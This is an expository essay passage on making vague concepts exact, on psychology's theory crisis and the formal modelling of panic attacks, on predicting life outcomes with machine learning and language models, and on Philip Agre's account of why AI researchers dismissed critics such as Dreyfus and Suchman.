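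### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap agreed that many everyday concepts were too vague for science, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described how to replace them. He called this "explication". One of his examples was the word "fish", which people had once used for more or less anything that lives in the water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales. Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement:

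- It should be similar to the old concept, so that one can use it in most of the same cases.
- It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use.
- It should be fruitful, which means that people can state many general laws or prove many theorems with it.
- It should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap thought a replacement concept could be less similar to the original if that made it more fruitful, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. He also thought it made no sense to ask whether a replacement was true, only whether it was satisfactory. By the same standard, zoologists were free to replace their concept of fish again. Eronen and Bringmann note that zoologists have since divided the fishes into several classes based on evolutionary relationships.

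P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected in 1963 that this often changes the subject. He argued that someone puzzled by an everyday concept, such as knowledge or responsibility, isn't helped by a different concept designed for science. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but not for cutting slices for a microscope.

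It depends on the job, then, and AI's concept of a plan is a good illustration.

The concept of a plan in STRIPS, the 1971 planning program, is exact, simple and very fruitful, and someone who wants to write planning programs need not worry about Strawson's objection. The objection does apply to a researcher who uses that concept to answer whether people plan their mornings. Someone has to check that the new concept still answers the old question, because making it more exact doesn't ensure that it does.

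### No definite predictions

In 1973 Newell complained that psychologists' experiments were not producing cumulative knowledge. Five years later Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, argued that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology are rarely confirmed or refuted and mostly fade away. He blamed the way psychologists tested them. *Invisible hands and fine calipers* (Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues, 2021) explains that psychologists usually predicted only that two things would be related. But nearly any two psychological variables are at least weakly correlated, so with enough participants such a prediction will probably come true even if the theory is wrong. Meehl wanted riskier predictions, for example that a correlation would be 0.55.

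A theory has to be quite specific to yield a number like that, and Robinaugh and colleagues think Meehl gave psychologists little help in building one. They recommend writing theories as equations or programs. The cognitive scientist Paul Smaldino had argued similarly in "Models Are Stupid, and We Need More of Them" (2017) that a crude formal model at least makes plain what it leaves out. Robinaugh and colleagues write that it is better to be precise and wrong than to be imprecise, which is almost what Agre reported hearing from computer people.

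Their main example is the psychologist David Clark's 1986 theory of panic attacks. Someone notices a bodily sensation, such as a racing heart, and takes it as a sign of danger. The fear makes the heart race more, which seems to confirm the danger, and this vicious circle ends in a panic attack. The theory sounds complete and has been very influential.

Turning the theory into equations requires deciding how strongly arousal affects perceived threat at each level, and how strongly threat affects arousal. Robinaugh and colleagues tried a straight line and an S-shaped curve for each effect, which gave four versions of the theory. They also added a process by which the body calms itself, because a vicious circle alone doesn't explain why an attack ends. With two straight lines, a simulated person whose arousal varied naturally went through persistent, fairly severe swings. Only the version with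 a straight line from threat to arousal and an S-shaped curve from arousal to threat produced anything like panic attacks. In that version, the person was calm most of the time and had occasional sudden surges that passed.

Arithmetic suggests why the effects of arousal on threat and of threat on arousal can't both be straight lines. Suppose each unit of arousal adds m units of threat, and each unit of threat adds n units of arousal. A small jolt of arousal then comes back multiplied by m × n. If m × n is less than 1, every jolt dies away. If it is more than 1, every jolt grows until the calming process stops it, even one from climbing the stairs. But people with panic disorder get through most jolts unharmed and are occasionally overwhelmed, so the theory needs a threshold.

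Robinaugh and others published a fuller model in *Advancing the network theory of mental disorders* (2024). Its supplement, *A Detailed Overview of Model Equations*, gives all the equations. Without random fluctuations, the person's surroundings and their attempts to escape, the core is:

rate of change of A = 0.5 × (T − H − A)

rate of change of T = 1 / (1 + e^(−16.8(A − 0.5))) − T

rate of change of H = 0.05 × (1 / (1 + e^(−20(A − 0.4))) − 0.5H)

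A is arousal, T is perceived threat, H is the calming process, and time is in minutes. In the first equation, arousal moves towards T − H. In the second, threat moves towards a value that depends on arousal through an S-shaped curve. Holding arousal at 0.4 makes threat settle at about 0.16, which is too low to sustain that arousal, so arousal falls once released. Holding it at 0.6 makes threat settle at about 0.84, and arousal rises once released.

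Meanwhile H grows slowly, because the rate in its equation is only 0.05. After about six minutes of high arousal, H passes 0.28. *Analyzing multidimensional formal dynamic models in psychology* (Cui, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panic state then no longer exists and the person can only calm down.

The midpoint in the second equation depends on how firmly the person believes that arousal is dangerous. In the model it is 0.25^S, where S measures this belief from 0 to 1. The equations above use S = 0.5, which gives a midpoint of 0.5. For someone fully convinced (S = 1), the midpoint drops to 0.25, so a much smaller jolt can set off an attack.

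Clark's verbal theory did not specify the shape of either effect, how fast each process runs, or what ends an attack, and its predictions depend on all of these. Psychologists had done little research on the shapes, so the modellers had to choose them. The 2024 article therefore lists questions for further research, and it also shows that the theory can explain the main features of panic disorder.

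The formal work also went slightly wrong. Cui and colleagues analysed which features of the equations produce the attacks, and concluded that the 2021 claim about the four versions was probably mistaken. They found that attacks occur because the feedback loop between arousal and threat can settle into either a calm or a panicked state, and a slower process removes the panicked one. They built a version with two S-shaped curves that also produces panic attacks. Robinaugh and colleagues had shown exactly what four programs did, but those results did not establish what every other program of the same kind would do. Finding the mistake took more mathematics, which is a point in favour of formalising.

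Another example in the 2021 article concerns couples, who tend to resemble each other in attractiveness, intelligence and other traits. One theory is that this happens because everyone pursues the most attractive partner available. The verbal theory didn't specify how people combine several traits into one judgement. Suppose someone's ideal partner scores 8 for kindness and 8 for intelligence. Xavier scores 8 and 4, and Yusuf scores 6 and 5. Someone who counts the traits within a point of the ideal prefers Xavier, who has one. Someone who goes by overall distance from the ideal prefers Yusuf, whose distance is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6, compared with Xavier's 4. Robinaugh and colleagues found that couples came to resemble each other in simulations that used distance, but not in ones that counted acceptable traits.

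This is good evidence that verbal theories often make no definite predictions. It is weaker evidence that they can't, since the turn-taking rules do make definite predictions.

### No agreed tests

In *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, Oberauer and Lewandowsky trace part of psychology's trouble with unrepeatable findings to the weak logical link between theories and the experiments meant to test them. One example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control can be used up. In 2016 a group of laboratories repeated one of the experiments, following a plan they had registered in advance. The average difference between people who had supposedly used up their self-control and people who hadn't was close to zero, at 0.04 standard deviations.

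A supporter of the theory could deny that this result refutes it by arguing that the experiment never depleted anyone's self-control. Eronen and Bringmann report that psychologists had not validated the tasks they used to deplete it. When researchers later examined a popular one, in which people cross out letters according to complicated rules, they found no evidence that it affected self-control. We may therefore learn little about the theory from the failed experiment, or from successful ones that used the task.

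*Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* (Oude Maatman, 2025) argues that this difficulty is general. Every experiment tests a theory together with many other assumptions, such as that the measurements are valid, that the assistant followed the instructions and that the participants like chocolate. If the prediction fails, any of these could be the reason. If an assumption is false, even a successful prediction doesn't support the theory. Astronomers should ignore an estimate of a star's brightness that someone made by looking at Christmas lights on the ceiling, even if the number happens to be right.

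Writing the theory as equations doesn't make the other assumptions true. The panic model defines perceived threat exactly, but a psychologist testing it still has to measure perceived threat in someone who is panicking. *The Weight of Cognitions in Panic*, a study that failed to find support for the idea that catastrophic thoughts cause panic attacks, acknowledges that such theories can seem unfalsifiable because the thoughts are hard to measure. This is the same problem of construct validity that AI researchers have with their benchmarks.

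Eronen and Bringmann add that the subject matter of psychology makes causes hard to establish. To find out whether one mental state causes another, researchers would ideally change the first and leave everything else alone, but nobody can do this with self-control. Resisting cookies may also make people bored or annoyed, and that could be why they do worse on the puzzle. Eronen and Bringmann doubt that formalising theories will bring large advances while psychologists have so few solid findings to build on. Oude Maatman goes further and thinks formalising could make things worse if it replaced careful verbal reasoning about what an experiment tests. All three accept that formal models can be useful. Robinaugh and colleagues might reply that building a model is a good way to discover which findings are missing, as it was with panic.

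Philosophers mostly lack experiments, but they can test a definition by looking for counterexamples. For a long time, many of them thought that knowledge was true belief held for a good reason. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published three pages of counterexamples. In a simpler one, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. They have a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most people would not say that they know what time it is. Most philosophers accepted that the definition had failed. Hanks and McDermott used a story about a gun in much the same way to show that the persistence rule failed.

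### No convergence

After Gettier, philosophers did not agree on a new definition of knowledge. They find it easier to agree that a theory is wrong than to agree on a right one, so McCarthy and Hayes's complaint about 2,500 years without agreement is partly justified.

The question is whether vagueness is to blame. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, suggests that it often isn't. You can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Then the expected winnings are:

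- closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So it seems that you should take only the closed box. But the money is already there or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. Philosophers have developed each argument into a mathematical theory of rational choice. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Both sides understand the terms and the arithmetic, and can state their answer exactly. They disagree about whether a rational person should care about what a choice causes or about what it is evidence for.

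Philosophy's record also looks worse than it is because its successful parts tend to become separate fields. Russell remarked that once definite knowledge about a subject becomes possible, people stop calling it philosophy. For example, Gottlob Frege and Russell developed much of modern logic to answer philosophical questions about mathematics, and it now belongs at least as much to mathematics and computer science as to philosophy.

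Economics is a better test of whether formalisation helps, because economists have used mathematics heavily for generations. Doyle thought some of them were ahead of AI. Yet in "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth" (2015), Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, complained that his colleagues were failing to reach a consensus. He accused some of them of using mathematics to protect positions they already held.

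Romer's complaint was about the link between words and symbols. When Robert Solow put "capital" into his equations in 1956, readers could connect the symbol to machines and buildings that people can count and price. Romer contrasted this with a 2010 paper whose equations included a factor of production called "location". He thought the paper gave no idea of what a unit of location was or how to measure its price. Even if the mathematics were flawless, readers would learn little about the world from it. The term would also fail McDermott's test, since little would change if one renamed "location" G1073.

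Romer took one side in a dispute about growth theory, so we can't assume his account of his opponents' motives is neutral. He supported using mathematics in economics, as long as it was closely tied to words and measurements. But if he is even partly right, a field can be thoroughly formal and still have unclear terms and endless disputes.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Perhaps the social sciences do badly because people's lives are hard to predict, whatever methods one uses. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this, the Fragile Families Challenge. Social scientists had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child and recorded thousands of variables about each. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers the data up to age nine and some of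 the results from age fifteen, and asked them to predict the rest. The six outcomes included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Many of the teams used machine learning.

The organisers scored the predictions on families whose results the teams had not seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is still √0.8, or about 89%, of what it would be if one guessed the average every time.

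The organisers had also fitted a simple regression with four variables, three about the mother and one about how the child or family was doing at age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate. Teams tended to make poor predictions for the same families, whichever technique they used.

The teams in the Challenge had AI's methods and still predicted badly, which counts against the idea that social scientists fail at prediction because they lack those methods. Someone who accepts the diagnosis could reply that the survey's questions were too vague, or that 4,000 families are too few for machine learning, and the Challenge's results don't rule out either explanation. But social scientists may still understand what affects children's lives, just as doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer but can't predict which smokers will get it.

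Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. In "The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks" (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues divide the error into two parts. One would remain even with unlimited families to learn from, because important events happened after the data ended or because nobody had asked about them. The other comes from having too few families to learn the best prediction rule, and only this part would shrink with more data of the same kind. The researchers relied on long conversations, which are among the least formal methods in social science, to understand why some of the field's most formal methods had failed.

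Language models have since done much better at a different task. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages or questions and compare the average responses. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to predict how Americans would respond. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and it did at least as well on unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. This shows that the results of these experiments follow regular patterns. It doesn't show that GPT-4 got the sizes of the effects right, because a correlation can be high even if every prediction is double the real effect.

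In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own mathematical models in nearly every experiment they compared. Centaur makes the kind of definite predictions Meehl wanted, but it has billions of adjustable numbers, and its success doesn't by itself provide a theory of why people choose as they do.

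Predicting what one particular person will do remains much harder. Also in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", language models given extensive information about individual people, and compared the models' answers with those people's own answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation was about 0.2. This is lower than GPT-4's 0.85 partly because averaging an experiment's results cancels out much of what is peculiar to each participant. The Fragile Families teams had to predict individual families six years ahead, so the success with survey experiments does not show that a language model would have beaten them.

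These models complicate the diagnosis in another way. As with stories like Fred's, GPT-4 learned to predict the results of many of the experiments without a formal theory. It learned from ordinary writing, which is full of the loose words that AI researchers used to complain about.

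## Why were AI's critics dismissed, and why did Agre put understanding before criticism?

AI researchers mostly rejected criticism from philosophers and social scientists, even though those fields can be exact in ways of their own. After years of failing to persuade his colleagues, Agre concluded that critics would do better if they first understood why AI researchers thought as they did. Two earlier disputes, one from the 1960s and one from 1993, help explain the resistance he faced.

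### Dreyfus and Papert

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, had an AI programme headed by Newell and Simon. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whose brother worked there, to evaluate it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this early success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold.

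Dreyfus started from Simon's 1957 prediction that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. Simon had also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would be programs or statements about programs. With two years left, Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. He found that work on problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had likewise succeeded quickly and then met unexpected difficulty.

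Dreyfus argued that people can do three things that nobody could program a digital computer to do: keep a great many facts at the edge of awareness without going through them one by one, tell what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. For example, a chess player needs to know whether a piece is in danger. This depends on other features of the position, some of which depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A human player makes the idea of danger only as precise as the next move requires. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to either stop this circular analysis at an arbitrary point and play crudely, or continue it forever.

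Seymour Papert, Minsky's collaborator at MIT, replied in January 1968 with a long draft called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He pointed out that circles of this kind are often harmless:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Papert accused Dreyfus of repeatedly concluding that no procedure could exist because he couldn't think of one. In one pair of simultaneous equations, for example, you need y to find x and x to find y, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1.

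Papert also caught Dreyfus in a mistake about checkers. Dreyfus had written that a program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. A typical position has about seven legal moves, which gives 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined a million of these a second would need about 2,500 years. Papert allowed that Dreyfus might have meant "twenty or fewer", but another MIT professor had relied on the remark and repeated the impossible version.

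Before he wrote this reply, Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and enjoyed watching him lose. A computing newsletter printed the game alongside Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs that existed when he wrote it, which is a fair reading of the remark. But he had also written that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and his defeat was evidence against that.

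Papert's reply is rude, but most of his technical points are correct. He is less convincing when he says it would be easier to accuse Simon of underestimating AI's achievements and prospects than of exaggerating them. Simon had predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. When Papert wrote his reply, that deadline had passed two months earlier and no computer was close to the title.

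Their argument over betting on horses is harder to settle. Dreyfus observed that the winner may depend on the horse's form, but also on whether it is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. He argued that a machine that left out such factors would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that most people would too. He thought Dreyfus used "intelligence" to mean something infallible when proving that machines lack it, but used the word in its ordinary sense when judging AI.

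Agre later made much the same complaint about "planning", and it's a good one. But it doesn't explain how a program should find the few facts that matter among the many that might. McCarthy and Hayes published a related difficulty, the frame problem, the following year.

Papert called Dreyfus's claims about infinite human abilities "intolerably vague", and showed that when he tried to make them precise, they became either implausible or trivially true. His main objection was that Dreyfus had judged a technical field without learning it, and he didn't dismiss philosophy as a whole. He thought students of robotics might gain from reading the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and that philosophers might be able to clarify AI's concepts, though he found it hard to imagine how they could do so without understanding the technical problems.

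Dreyfus's predictions have fared badly, though he was right about some of the methods of his time. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, notes that systems based on neural networks now outperform people in three of the four areas Dreyfus had called stagnant, all but problem solving. That exception is now out of date, given results such as the Navier–Stokes proof. Dreyfus expected that major progress in translation and in recognising varied patterns would need an entirely different sort of computer, but it came on digital computers. The programs that achieved it learn patterns from examples, though, and researchers had failed for decades to achieve it with rules they wrote themselves.

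### Suchman, Vera and Simon

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, based her criticism of AI on watching people use a photocopier. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people using one with a built-in help system, which tried to infer what they were planning and display the right instruction. The system could detect only things like button presses, not what the users were looking at or saying to each other. When they misunderstood an instruction, it could easily continue without detecting the problem.

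Suchman concluded that AI researchers confused plans with the actions people take in a particular situation, which she called situated actions. Someone about to canoe through rapids may well plan a route, but once in the water, she wrote, they effectively abandon the plan and rely on their skills. She thought plans help people get into a good position before they act and explain afterwards what they did, but do not control the details of the action.

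In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) found this hard to reconcile with what canoeists and stunt performers know about risk. They thought anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to get into the canoe. They added that most plans are not fixed sequences of actions. A good plan for rapids includes a rough route and ways of getting back to it after avoiding a rock, and a chess player looks many moves ahead just to choose the next one.

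One could test part of this disagreement by having some canoeists study a route down the left of a river and others a route down the right, then making both groups dodge the same log in the middle. If each group tends to return to its planned side, the plan is still affecting what they do in the water. Suchman could accept this result and still deny that the plan specifies their strokes.

Vera and Simon's larger claim was that programs built in the spirit of situated action were ordinary symbolic programs. Their examples included Pengi, which Agre's fellow student David Chapman wrote with some help from Agre. Pengi played a video game called Pengo, which Spector describes in *Situated Activity*. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide.

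A conventional program might have given each bee a name, such as BEE-7, and planned a sequence of moves. Pengi instead decided what to do from moment to moment, using descriptions like "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me", which could refer to one bee now and another a second later. Agre and Chapman therefore thought Pengi did without symbols in the traditional sense.

Vera and Simon thought "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" was a symbol, since it stands for any bee doing the chasing. If it isn't one, they argued, neither are "that block" and "she". They mentioned a program that played Super Mario Bros. 3 using descriptions such as "closest-enemy". Its builders had used Soar, a standard example of a symbolic system.

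Vera and Simon were right by their own definition, on which a symbol is a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that stands for something. Pengi clearly had internal states that stood for bees, so it doesn't support the more extreme claims that intelligent action needs no representation. But the definition rules out very little. Vera and Simon were willing to count nerve impulses as symbols, and it is hard to think of anything that recognises a situation and responds to it without using symbols in this sense. The definition therefore can't help a programmer choose between naming every bee and tracking only whichever one is dangerous, the choice that interested Agre and Chapman.

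The journal also printed replies, including Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993) and Agre's *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993). Agre's complaint that colleagues would redescribe any new program in the old terms is based mostly on his memory, but Vera and Simon provide published evidence for it. In a footnote, they also remarked on how much situated action resembled behaviourism, a comparison Agre reported hearing from colleagues.

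The psychologist Donald Norman thought such reactions were common in science. He wrote in 1993, in a passage quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*, that supporters of a new approach stress the flaws of the old one, while defenders of the old one play down its difficulties and discount "even the novelty of the new". Peter Slezak, who had used discovery programs to argue against the sociologists of science, took a position between the two camps. He wrote in *Situated cognition* that Vera and Simon had rebutted many of their opponents' claims but overlooked an important reading of them, and that the whole debate depended on puzzles familiar from the history of philosophy and psychology.

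### Agre's own way out

Agre knew how AI researchers heard such criticism because he had once heard it the same way. Halfway through his first year of graduate school, he realised he knew little besides mathematics and computers, so he took a year off to travel and read. When he came back, he still couldn't find an original thesis topic. Everything he tried led him to a few existing techniques. His work on learning concepts, for example, kept ending in a lattice.

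A toy example shows why the lattice seemed inescapable. Suppose a program has to learn a concept from blocks that are red or blue, large or small, and cubes or pyramids. Its teacher says that a large red cube and a large red pyramid are examples of the concept, but a large blue cube isn't. Only four descriptions fit the first two blocks:

| Possible concept | Fits the two examples | Fits the large blue cube |
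|---|---|---|
| large and red | yes | no |
| red | yes | no |
| large | yes | yes |
| any block | yes | yes |

The blue cube rules out the last two. A small red block would decide between the others, since it is an example if the concept is "red" but not if it is "large and red". These descriptions form a lattice, in which any two have a narrowest description that covers both and a broadest one that falls under both. "Large and red" is the narrowest description that covers the two examples, and "any block" is the broadest. Learning means moving around this lattice, however the programmer writes the program.

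That is true only because the example assumes that somebody has chosen the features, that the teacher labels every block correctly, and that the concept has a sharp boundary. A child learning what counts as a mess has none of these advantages. Agre could not recognise such things as assumptions at the time, because everything he had read in AI shared them.

Reading outside AI didn't help Agre at first, because he tried to turn every text into a description of a mechanism. He later noted that phenomenology sounds like mysticism to technical people who read it this way, because it seems to describe mechanisms that couldn't exist. He began learning about phenomenology by seeking out people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI, including Dreyfus and Suchman. They led him to Heidegger and to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied the methods people use to make sense of everyday life.

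*The Archaeology of Knowledge*, by the French philosopher Michel Foucault, finally helped Agre examine AI's assumptions. Foucault suggested that when two schools of thought conflict, one should ask whether they belong to a single system of ideas, and how that system arose, instead of deciding which is right. Agre's training had taught him only to choose between behaviourism and the psychology of mental processes that replaced it. With Foucault's approach, he could ask what the two had in common.

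Agre thought he could absorb Foucault because the book was structural enough to suit his technical habits of mind. Foucault's critics often disliked it for being so structural. Agre's experience suggests that AI's critics don't always have to use the field's own language, but it helps if they offer ideas that a technical reader can start using before fully understanding them.

### Why Pengi was not a clean break

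Agre wanted to replace AI's picture of a mind solving problems with one of a person dealing with familiar surroundings. He later found that Pengi had kept more of the old picture than he and Chapman intended. Pengi's view of the game was from directly above, like the player's, and it had no body to give it a particular location. Anything on the screen might therefore matter at any moment, and Pengi had to work hard to keep its attention on the right objects. It could track an object only by following it across the screen.

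RA, an earlier program of Agre's, had a similar flaw. It improvised with toy blocks, but each block had its name written on it, as if the program's symbols were part of the world. This meant RA never had to work out which block was which.

Agre thought each program had introduced useful methods and didn't regard either as a failure, but he stopped believing that anyone could start AI over from scratch. A new idea about people has to become a new technique, and any worthwhile program also needs many other techniques, most of them borrowed from existing work. The borrowed techniques tend to bring back the old assumptions. In a published exchange, Agre and Terry Winograd, another AI researcher who had turned critic, each argued that the other's alternative was less new than it sounded, and Agre later came to think they were both right.

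The ideas eventually found a wider audience. Chapman wrote on his website, Meaningness, that a 2015 summary of research on "embodied" cognition, which treats thinking as bound up with bodily activity, opens almost exactly like a paper he and Agre wrote in 1986. He had intense mixed feelings about this.

### "Build something better"

When Agre explained his ideas to other AI researchers, they usually told him that everybody would believe him if he wrote a program that solved problems better than anyone else's. He felt sure that this was wrong long before he could explain why.

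He eventually gave three reasons. If every paper has to present a working system, much useful criticism of existing systems will never appear in print. The demand also treats AI purely as engineering, although AI researchers often made scientific claims about knowledge, learning or language. One can criticise such a claim because it doesn't fit the evidence, without having built anything. Agre found that many researchers regarded this kind of criticism as beside the point, and explained that their systems had knowledge in general, as opposed to human knowledge. They would then compare the systems with people anyway. (He made an exception for Newell and Simon's group, which did try to match human behaviour.)

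His last reason was that the demand rules out alternatives in advance, because colleagues will describe the critic's program in the vocabulary the critic rejects, as Vera and Simon did with Pengi.

Even so, "excludes" is too strong. Neural networks spent decades at the margins of AI, and their supporters won over most of the field after 2012 largely by building systems that recognised images better than anyone else's. They met the demand and replaced much of AI's older vocabulary, probably helped by competing at tasks everyone already accepted. The demand is much harder to meet for someone who thinks the task rests on a mistake. Suchman argued that people's actions don't follow plans in the way AI researchers supposed, and a better program for guessing photocopier users' plans would be poor evidence for that.

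### The argument for understanding first

Agre doesn't set out his argument for understanding first as a series of premises, but one can assemble it from his chapter:

1. AI researchers' confidence in formal methods rests on real achievements, and they will think a critic who ignores these is ignorant.
2. They are committed to a method of building things, so refuting the theory behind one program doesn't touch what they care about most.
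3. They tend to hear the vocabulary of other fields as a bad description of a mechanism, which makes it sound like mysticism or a defence of vagueness.
4. People can keep up habits of thought without knowing it, through the words and routines they learn. AI researchers mostly lacked this idea, so they took criticism of their habits as an accusation of dishonesty.
5. Critics who want to change AI should therefore begin by understanding the experiences and habits of the people who do it.

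The quarrel over *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* supports the first two premises well. Papert was angriest about Dreyfus's technical ignorance, and complained that Dreyfus treated the difficulties of particular programs as obstacles for all possible programs. The third premise is less certain because it depends heavily on Agre's experience. Papert's remark that "existential phenomenologists" could not be relevant to playing ping-pong does come fairly close to it.

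The dispute is a poor example of the fourth premise, because Papert was replying to an actual accusation, not misreading a neutral account of habits as one. Dreyfus wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon had "kept silent" while their program lost and a myth about its strength spread, and that one of Simon's articles misleadingly implied more progress than there was.

The conclusion, too, is only about how to change AI researchers' minds. It doesn't follow that criticism from someone who lacks this understanding is false, or that critics should keep quiet until they have it.

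Agre also argued that when a project seems to rest on a mistaken view of people, the critic should work out what trouble the mistake ought to cause in practice, and then look for it. Suppose a robot plans every step of tidying a room before it moves. If this is a poor way to act in a changing world, the robot should run into trouble when somebody walks in and picks up a cup. If its builders report no such trouble, the critic can check whether they always tested it in an empty room. When the trouble does appear, Agre wanted researchers to ask what it revealed about their ideas, change those ideas and build again, rather than have critics announce that they had refuted AI.

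This proposal has a real advantage over Dreyfus's approach, because AI researchers can recognise the trouble without first accepting the critic's philosophy.

### Reasons to criticise anyway

Critics can be right without being sympathetic or well informed. Dreyfus made elementary mistakes, but he was right that Simon's timetable was unrealistic and that the programs of the 1960s would not keep improving until they could translate. RAND had asked him for an evaluation, and an organisation deciding what to fund has good reason to want researchers' promises compared with their results, whether or not the researchers feel understood.

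Agre could reply that Dreyfus changed few minds inside AI and gave Papert an excuse to avoid the better parts of Dreyfus's argument. But Dreyfus did help to change Agre's mind. If all critics had waited until they could write sympathetically about AI, a dissatisfied graduate student like Agre would have had fewer people to seek out.

A more troubling objection is that Agre puts most of the work on the people whom AI researchers dismissed. Sociologists would have to learn how programmers think, while programmers could go on ignoring sociology. This demand looks unreasonable for people who just have to live with a system. If a program wrongly denies someone a loan, they shouldn't have to appreciate how exciting it was to get the program running. Agre's critical technical practice also requires technical people to examine their own language and history, but he could not make them do it. His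 advice about patience is most useful to critics who have time and a secure job.

Understanding a field can also turn into deference. A critic who learns to see it as its members do may stop noticing what seemed odd at first. Agre knew this danger well, having spent years getting out of AI's way of thinking. His best protection was to predict specific problems, because a critic who has written down what should go wrong is less likely to stop looking for it. But this works only for faults that cause technical problems. Someone may object to building a program for guiding weapons even if it works exactly as its designers intended.

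It may also do little good to understand researchers if funding and power determine what they work on. Agre's own career is an example. He noted that the Pengi paper became popular partly because the American military had become interested in battlefield robots that could act on their own, which needed programs that could cope with unpredictable surroundings. He and Chapman had hoped to provoke reflection, but AI researchers and the military's research agency quickly agreed on the need for "autonomous agents", with little help from the two of them. He wondered whether the same shift explained why MIT had tolerated their strange investigations for so long, but concluded that he could not know.

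Agre does not really have an answer to this objection. Understanding a field should include understanding who pays for it, and his chapter covers that in some detail, but a researcher who accepts everything in the chapter still needs funding.

### What became of critical technical practice

By 1997 Agre had largely given up on this path himself, writing that it was "probably not my own path any more". His idea did better in human-computer interaction than in AI. Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, drew attention to a workshop on critical technical practice at the following year's main conference in that field. As he described it, questioning the foundations of technical work was also a way to open up new technical possibilities.

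Phoebe Sengers and colleagues developed the idea in "Reflective Design" (2005), where they argued that both designers and users should reflect critically on the assumptions built into technology. One of their projects, Affector, was a video link between the offices of two friends. It distorted the video according to rules that the friends could adjust, and the friends decided what the distortions meant. Designers who want a computer to convey someone's mood usually define a set of emotions and program the computer to detect them. Affector's designers did not do this because they had questioned the assumption that a computer needs a model of emotion to help people communicate it.

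This is much closer to what Agre wanted than a philosophical attack on emotion-detecting software would have been. It may also have been easier in human-computer interaction than in AI, because interaction designers already worked with anthropologists such as Suchman. They could also count a device as a success if users found it interesting, whereas an AI researcher who gave up on modelling emotion would have had no score to report.

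In "Critical Technical Awakenings" (2021), Malik and Malik looked beyond Agre to others from computing who have described "waking up" from a narrowly technical view of social problems. They explained these awakenings with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire's idea of critical consciousness, in which people come to see the social forces behind a situation they had taken for granted and begin to act on it. They hoped this explanation would help others encourage such awakenings deliberately.

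Their approach makes Agre's experience seem less peculiar. But people whose thinking changes sometimes write about it, while people who read the same books and carry on as before rarely do. We therefore can't tell from these accounts whether Foucault, a sympathetic critic or frustration with a thesis causes the change.

Some humanities scholars have since called for higher standards in their own field's criticism of AI. In "The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic" (2024), Fabian Offert and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal complained that critics often draw large conclusions from a few outputs of a model, or rely on theories about older kinds of computing, and they called for closer engagement with the technology. Papert had similarly complained that Dreyfus drew general conclusions from chess programs that were several years old and probably full of bugs. Such complaints are probably easier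 to accept from fellow critics than from Papert, who had arranged a chess game that Dreyfus lost.

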